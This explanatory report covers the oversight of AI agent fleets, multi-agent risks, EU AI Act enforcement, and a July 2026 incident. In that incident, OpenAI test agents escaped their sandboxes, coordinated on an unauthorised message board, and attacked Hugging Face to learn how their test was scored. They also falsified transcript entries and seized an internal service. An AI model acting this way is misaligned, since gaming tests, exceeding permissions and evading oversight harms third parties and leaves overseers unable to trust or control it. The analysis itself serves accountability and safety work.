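# Who would oversee fleets of AI agents: regulators, liability and institutions over the next decade

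## What an agent fleet is and why checking each agent is not enough

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. While a chatbot can answer a question about train times, an agent with access to a browser and a payment card can book the ticket. Most current agents run on large language models, as chatbots do. Companies now run agents by the thousand, and agents belonging to different companies increasingly deal with one another. This creates a problem for regulators, courts and the companies themselves, because a group of agents can cause harm that inspecting each agent separately would not reveal.

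The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, draws on several competing definitions without choosing among them. A regulator who wants to count agents, or to attach legal duties to them, has to define the term first.

### Agents, operators and groups

An agent usually involves two parties, a developer and an operator. The developer is the company that trains the model the agent runs on. The operator, called the "deployer" in EU law, is the company or person that deploys the agent and sets its task and permissions. For example, if a furniture retailer buys access to an AI company's model and has it answer customer complaints, the retailer is the operator and the AI company is the developer. One company can be both.

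An agent fleet consists of many agents run by one operator, often copies of one model that share tools and messages. A retailer that runs 100 agents to read complaints and pay refunds has a fleet. The retailer chose the model, holds the records, and can in principle switch all the agents off.

In an open agent population, many separate operators run agents that interact on shared networks or markets. No single party is in charge, holds all the records or can stop every agent.

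Both kinds of group can produce an emergent outcome, which is a result of agents interacting that no single agent was instructed to produce and that tests of single agents did not show. Even very simple software can do this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how two pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other in 2011 until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Neither seller wanted that price. An inspector who looked at either program alone would have found a rule that sets a price based on a competitor's, which is an ordinary business practice.

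### Moltbook, an open population

The best-known open population so far is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026. As on Reddit, accounts post in topic communities, comment, and vote on each other's contributions. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), Moltbook is a side activity for agents that are also used elsewhere, for example as personal assistants or coding tools.

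Within days the site reported 1.5 million registered agents. At the end of January, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read or change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per person. The site did not limit how fast one person could register accounts, so a short script could have created millions. It also had no way to tell an AI agent from a person with a script. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

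The 1.5 million is therefore a count of accounts, far fewer of which ever posted or commented. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that about 185,000 did, or about 12% of those registered. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counts 175,036 between launch and 29 March 2026, using a dataset that captured about 93% of posts and 79% of comments. The site's own counter later passed 2.8 million.

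Even the lower figures may include people. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as a language-model agent, but Wiz's findings make that assumption hard to defend. The evidence indicates that somewhat under 200,000 accounts were active and that an unknown share of them were agents acting on their own.

Moltbook also shows how the two kinds of group overlap. Owners had 88 accounts each on average, so the open population consisted largely of small fleets. The owners also depended on a part of the system that none of them controlled. Wiz could edit live posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions in text that thousands of agents read. Some private messages between agents, also exposed, contained working credentials for unrelated services, including OpenAI's. An owner who had tested an agent thoroughly before connecting it would not have discovered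 either danger.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together to reach it. The report illustrates this with a driving simulation in which one model had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the special training. Either convention works if everyone follows it, so each model would have passed a test on its own country's roads. The models date from 2023 and 40 runs is a small sample, but this reasoning doesn't depend on which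 models were used.

Conflict arises among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for anyone else. They give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The assistant serves its user faithfully, but if many people have one, nobody can get a table. In a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but making every agent loyal to its own user cannot remove such conflict, because the users want incompatible things.

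Collusion is cooperation where we want competition, usually at the expense of a third party. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs adapted their pricing to collude. The software was much simpler than today's agents, and the evidence is indirect because it comes from margins rather than an observed agreement. A competition authority would face the same difficulty, since the companies may not have exchanged messages or intended to collude.

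Miscoordination should become rarer as agents improve, since they will communicate better and predict each other more accurately. But conflict and collusion come from incentives, and Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents could make them worse.

The same authors list seven risk factors, mechanisms by which any of these failures can come about.

| Risk factor | How it leads to failure |
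|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows what another does not, so bargains fail or deception pays. |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links alters the whole group. Errors also build up as agents pass information along. |
| Selection pressures | Training and customer choice favour certain traits. Agents that compete for the same prize may become more aggressive or deceptive. |
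| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops, as trading programs did in the US "flash crash" of 2010. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises and so miss deals that both sides want, or they carry out a rigid threat by mistake. |
| Emergent agency | A combination of harmless agents has abilities or goals that none of them has alone. |
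| Multi-agent security | Attacks travel from agent to agent. In one simulation, a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through up to a million agents. |

The list is not meant to be complete, and the factors combine. A conflict can begin because one side lacks information, escalate through a feedback loop, and then persist because neither side can make a promise the other believes.

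### Correlated failure: a worked example

Correlated failure is a network effect in which many agents fail together because they share a model, a tool or a data source. Tests of single agents do not measure this effect.

Suppose each of the retailer's 100 refund agents has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, say by paying everyone who asks. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 per day, whether or not the agents have anything in common, because expected values add up. But how the failures are spread across days depends on what the agents share. In the table, "independent" means that each agent fails for its own reasons, and "one shared flaw" means that a single fault, with a 1% chance of appearing on a given day, makes all 100 fail.

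| | Independent | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agent fails | 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰, practically nil | 1% |
| Standard deviation | about 1 | about 10 |

If the agents fail independently, the retailer's staff deal with a faulty one on most days but never see a disaster. A shared flaw causes no visible trouble for about three months on average, and then every agent pays out at once. A backup agent does not help if it runs on the same model.

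Testing any one agent gives the same result in both columns, a failure rate of 1%. A short record of the whole fleet is misleading, because the fleet with the shared flaw has more days without a failure and so looks safer.

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. If ρ stands for the correlation between the failures of any two agents (0 when they are independent, 1 when they always fail together), the variance of the number of failures among n agents with failure rate p is

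n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ].

For the refund fleet, a correlation (ρ) of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 1 to about 3.3. An overseer therefore needs to estimate ρ as well as p, and can estimate ρ only by observing agents together or knowing what they have in common.

There are reasons to expect ρ to be well above zero. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so many agents run on a small number of models. Hammond and colleagues add that these models are trained on overlapping data, and sometimes on one another's output. They also note that newer developers have built competitive models more cheaply, which would tend to lower ρ. Their proposed remedies include using a mix of underlying models, releasing updates gradually, and monitoring for agents that behave alike.

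However, an operator that mixes models to avoid correlated failure may get more miscoordination. In the driving simulation, models without special training seldom got in each other's way, and problems arose when they had learned different conventions. There is no general rule for how much diversity is best.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Groups of agents can fail in ways their members do not, but they may also be able to do more than their members. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. It suggests that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally capable on their own. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI would arrive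 as a single model from a single developer.

Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trend. The first agent then writes the summary. Together they produce an analysis that none of them could have produced alone. The hypothesis extends this pattern to nearly everything people do.

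It rests on several assumptions:

- Single agents remain uneven, strong at some tasks and poor at others, so that they gain from working together.
- Cheap specialised agents stay attractive, because a top model costs too much for most jobs.
- Agents can find each other and exchange work through common technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent.
- Deploying agents becomes easy enough for the network to grow dense. If it stays costly, Tomašev and colleagues expect any general capability to come later.

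Newer evidence has weakened the first assumption. Tomašev and colleagues supported it partly by observing that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than three hours. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research group METR, had put the figure for one model at 16 hours or more. If single models continue to improve at that rate, one of them may become generally capable before any network does. The argument from cost would still hold, since a business may prefer a cheaper agent even when a better one exists.

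The patchwork is a hypothesis. Nobody has observed such a system, and Tomašev and colleagues state that their framework concerns a future network, not today's agents. A patchwork would also be hard to confirm, because it might have no clear moment of arrival, whereas a developer can test a single model before release. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks that no single member could, across a wide enough range of fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of work. If they are right, and a regulator's powers begin only when a developer's model passes some threshold, the network could pass that threshold while every model in it stays below.

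### The present scale

The largest fleet for which an operator has published figures belongs to Anthropic, an AI developer. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, gives a partial account of the agents at work on its own systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That figure counts agents running at once, so it is not comparable to Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations or its 175,000 to 185,000 active accounts.

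Human review cannot keep pace with a fleet of this size. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system looks at completed work and flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which people see about 50. These figures are Anthropic's own and cover one platform. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures, but other operators have no general duty to publish theirs.

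Fleets have also begun to cause harm outside the companies that run them. OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

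## How the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was investigated

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents causing harm as a group. OpenAI both trained the models and ran the agents, so one company held most of the evidence, which should have made the attack easier to investigate than an incident in an open population of agents. But the outsiders who studied the agents most closely saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

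### The attack

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment intended to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are faulty and cannot be solved in the intended way.

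METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the group. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 used a message board OpenAI had not authorised. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

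OpenAI found in its August 2026 technical report that the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

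The attack was an emergent outcome. OpenAI had not told any agent to attack Hugging Face, and METR judged that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even running for a long time. The attack was also partly a correlated failure, because most of the agents shared a model and many had received the same kind of faulty task.

### The sequence of events

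OpenAI traces the first messages between agents to May, two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the service and shuts it down. |
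| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
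| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report. METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry becomes public. |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission confirms an investigation. |
| October | The commission and California's attorney general issue subpoenas. |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI. |

OpenAI staff saw part of the problem before the attack. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says that in early July its incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the message board.

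OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face partly by chance, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, while OpenAI held the attackers' records but until then had not linked them to the attack.

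### What the two companies found

Hugging Face could examine its own systems without anyone's permission. Outside forensic specialists supported its work, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Co-founder Thomas Wolf said that safety restrictions on closed language models prevented the company from using them to analyse the attack, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. It had to use an open model instead.

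Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents had come looking for material that would help them pass the test, such as reference solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face had to infer this motive, because a record of actions shows only what the agents did.

OpenAI had access to the agents' full records and brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its main findings. OpenAI reached a similar view of the motive, concluding that the agents attacked other systems to complete their assigned tasks. It also offered a possible explanation for how the group formed. OpenAI had trained the internal research model while agents were already using an earlier message board, so the model may have picked up the habit in training, although the timing alone does not prove it.

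In its report, OpenAI explains at length why its technical controls failed, but says it is still reviewing how it responds to misbehaviour during training and testing. That review would need to cover why staff let the run continue in June.

### The outside review

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms for an independent study by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

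They studied a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before acting. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run new experiments on the main research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

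METR had much less evidence at first. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set. METR estimates that the final set captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The additional records corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. METR had thought a recurring term in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

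#### Motive

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of a break-in. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scoring worked.

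OpenAI had never included that check in its version of the test. As METR understands it, the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and passed.

In Hugging Face's account, the agents wanted solutions. METR's account differs and rests on better evidence, because METR could read the agents' messages and reasoning. Many agents had also concluded that their tasks had no solution to find. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither contains any suggestion that they set out to damage Hugging Face.

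#### How the group formed

The group began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent with an impossible task posted a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages between them.

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent with the same task arrived and became an organiser. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the rest useful information. Others pressed agents that were low on budget to volunteer.

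A large group was therefore already working together when, on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Their working notes show that they knew it was outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected the results to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

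METR could not establish where that inclination came from. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the agreed terms did not cover training.

#### What the review could not settle

The terms limited the review to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. They excluded the message boards from May, the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. METR could explain how the agents behaved but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier. It also did not verify OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication.

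Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three people could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice any of them lying deliberately, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

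The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. The falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at the scoring software rather than at people. More skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings and describes OpenAI as very forthcoming. Still, any investigator that depends on companies' invitations has a reason to avoid offending them.

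Shortly before the agreement, METR had proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reported. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out those investigations, or at least review them.

### Inquiries by public officials

In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird directed OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

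Senator Hawley, a Republican, then gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing after detecting the behaviour reckless, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. This was one of the decisions that METR's terms had prevented it from examining. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). A company does not have to answer a senator's letter. Compelling a reply would take a committee subpoena, which is a legally binding demand for evidence.

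The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has stronger powers and is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken early steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July, according to a person quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR.

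In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing material, and information about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It also plans to seek testimony from senior executives. The FTC is investigating whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, which it could determine without finding out why hundreds of agents joined an attack. It confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

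California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some influence over OpenAI through a binding agreement on the company's 2025 restructuring. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance.

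According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told the state's investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI may have volunteered the higher figure, since it says it was cooperating with Bonta's office.

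OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The case may help settle who pays for such an attack, but the court will mainly judge OpenAI's conduct rather than draw lessons for other operators.

### Comparison with air accident investigation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying. The table compares the NTSB's position with that of the outside investigators in the Hugging Face case.

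| Investigator | Power to compel evidence | Dependence on the company's consent | Duty to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | None | Complete | None |
| Senator Hawley | Only through a committee | High, for answers to a letter | None |
| FTC | Subpoena | Low | None; it chooses its cases |
| California attorney general | Subpoena | Low | None; the office chooses its cases |
| NTSB, after an air accident | Subpoena | Low | Required by law |

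The researchers who examined the agents' reasoning had no legal powers. Two agencies issued subpoenas about three months after the attack, and both were looking for violations of law. Neither the researchers nor the agencies had a duty to explain the incident. Whether a company must report an incident depends on the jurisdiction.

The NTSB combines the two roles. Airlines and manufacturers contribute engineers and technical knowledge, but the board directs the investigation and decides what to publish. It does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to hide mistakes, and courts and regulators can still pursue the same accident separately. OpenAI has no such protection when it admits an error, and California's lawsuit uses the company's own account of its incidents against it.

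Air accident investigators also have better records, because the law requires airliners to carry flight recorders built to survive a crash. OpenAI's agents could falsify parts of their own transcripts, and they had broken into some of OpenAI's infrastructure before the company copied the message board. An investigative body for agent fleets would need both records that the agents cannot alter and the power to demand those records.

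On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act to create a similar body. The National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would examine major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Like the NTSB, the board would not assign liability or enforce rules.

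Unlike the NTSB, the board would sit within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal agency whose own work might be relevant to an incident, and would need a majority vote of its members to open an investigation. Even a serious attack would therefore not automatically trigger one. The bill would set rules on access to information, and the board's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether those rules let it demand records from an unwilling company.

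Even a strong investigator needs someone to act on its recommendations. The NTSB had recommended for decades that aircraft carry systems that show pilots where nearby planes are, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. Lawmakers did not agree to require them on civilian aircraft until November 2026, almost two years after a collision near Washington killed 67 people.

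## What European Union law lets a regulator do about a fleet

The European Union regulates AI mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to companies anywhere if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use its output. Under the Act, regulators can demand documents, test models, take products off the market and impose large fines. They exercise these powers over a particular company's model or product, so they can deal with one operator's fleet more easily than with an open population of agents.

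### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind most agents, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect its surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems. An agent therefore usually comes under both sets of rules, one for the model inside it and one for the finished product.

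EU law calls a company that puts a model or a system on the market its "provider". A model's provider is its developer, and a system's provider is the company that builds a product on the model. That company may be the developer, the operator or a third company. For example, a retailer might buy its refund agents from a software firm that built them on an AI company's model, in which case the software firm is the system's provider.

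The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems intended for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

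The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

Many agents can do almost any office task, so their intended use is hard to define. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on this issue. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the draft, a general-purpose system would be high-risk unless its provider explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

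Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* says the same draft would treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. An employer that had one agent read job applications, another score them and a third write the rejections would still have to follow the high-risk rules. But a fleet that handles refunds has no high-risk purpose, so its operator would face few duties under the Act, however many agents it ran.

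An open population of agents fits neither category, because it is not a model and no provider has put it on the market as a system. Nugteren notes that the draft guidelines do not cover the collective risks of agents under separate control if no single configuration serves a high-risk purpose. A regulator could act against a particular agent on Moltbook, or against the developer of its model, but not against the population as a whole. A patchwork AGI would pose the same problem, because the threshold for systemic risk applies to single models.

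### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can:

- request documents and information from a developer (Article 91);
- evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient (Article 92);
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93);
- fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

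A developer can be fined for breaking the underlying rules, ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models they put on the market before August 2025 comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This exception matters little for the newest agents, which run on later models.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office supervises a system when the same company or group also developed its model. In those cases it can inspect the company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office would therefore be the single supervisor of a fleet of coding agents built by the company that trained their model. If a different company had built the agents, the AI Office would oversee the model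 and a national authority would oversee the agents.

An order against a model affects every agent that runs on it. Such an order would help if a flaw in the model caused many agents to fail together, but it would be a drastic response to one badly run fleet.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its powers within weeks. It sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. Some requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, while others covered copyright and training data. Such requests are a preliminary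 step and do not always lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Accounts differ on when the Commission first asked about escaped agents. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, connects these requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to three break-ins by an Anthropic model. But the August requests covered the same topics, so Virkkunen may have been describing those.

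On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

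The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

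#### Whether the Act covers testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply, because the incidents happened during tests and the Act contains exemptions for research. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, see the exclusion of research, testing and development as a gap in the law, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

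The Commission disagrees. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports one official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules inside a test environment, but would apply them if a model left it and affected the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Bloomberg's sources suggest a related argument, that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

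The Commission's position looks strongest for the minority of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. Most ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, and no EU court has decided whether the Act covers such a case.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a form for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

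Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment, as OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises.

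The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes that one system causes an incident and that the harm comes from one event. The paper cites a cyberattack, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to Claude, Anthropic's model, without revealing the purpose. The tasks did harm only in combination, so under the draft it is unclear whether anyone would have to report them.

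The pricing programs at German petrol stations pose a similar problem, because margins rise gradually, without any single event that a company would recognise as an incident. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticise the draft for giving users and researchers no way to report, although outsiders may be the first to notice a pattern that spans several companies.

Final guidelines were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The Commission does not appear to have published them, so the criticism remains unanswered. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the Commission time to revise the draft before companies have to rely on it.

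Without any change to the law, the final guidelines could meet part of the criticism by stating explicitly that an incident can lead to harm through a chain of events involving several systems. Article 3 of the Act leaves room for this reading because it defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms.

Establishing the causal chain would still be difficult. A provider must report when it finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, but it normally has only its own logs as evidence. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a group's failure 53.5% of the time, and the step where it went wrong 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the researchers had the full logs, which no single company would have after an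 incident in an open population.

The developer reports to the AI Office, while the system provider reports to a national authority. Neither body is certain to learn how the agents interacted.

### What the Code of Practice asks about interactions

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who follow it comply with the corresponding duties. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign.

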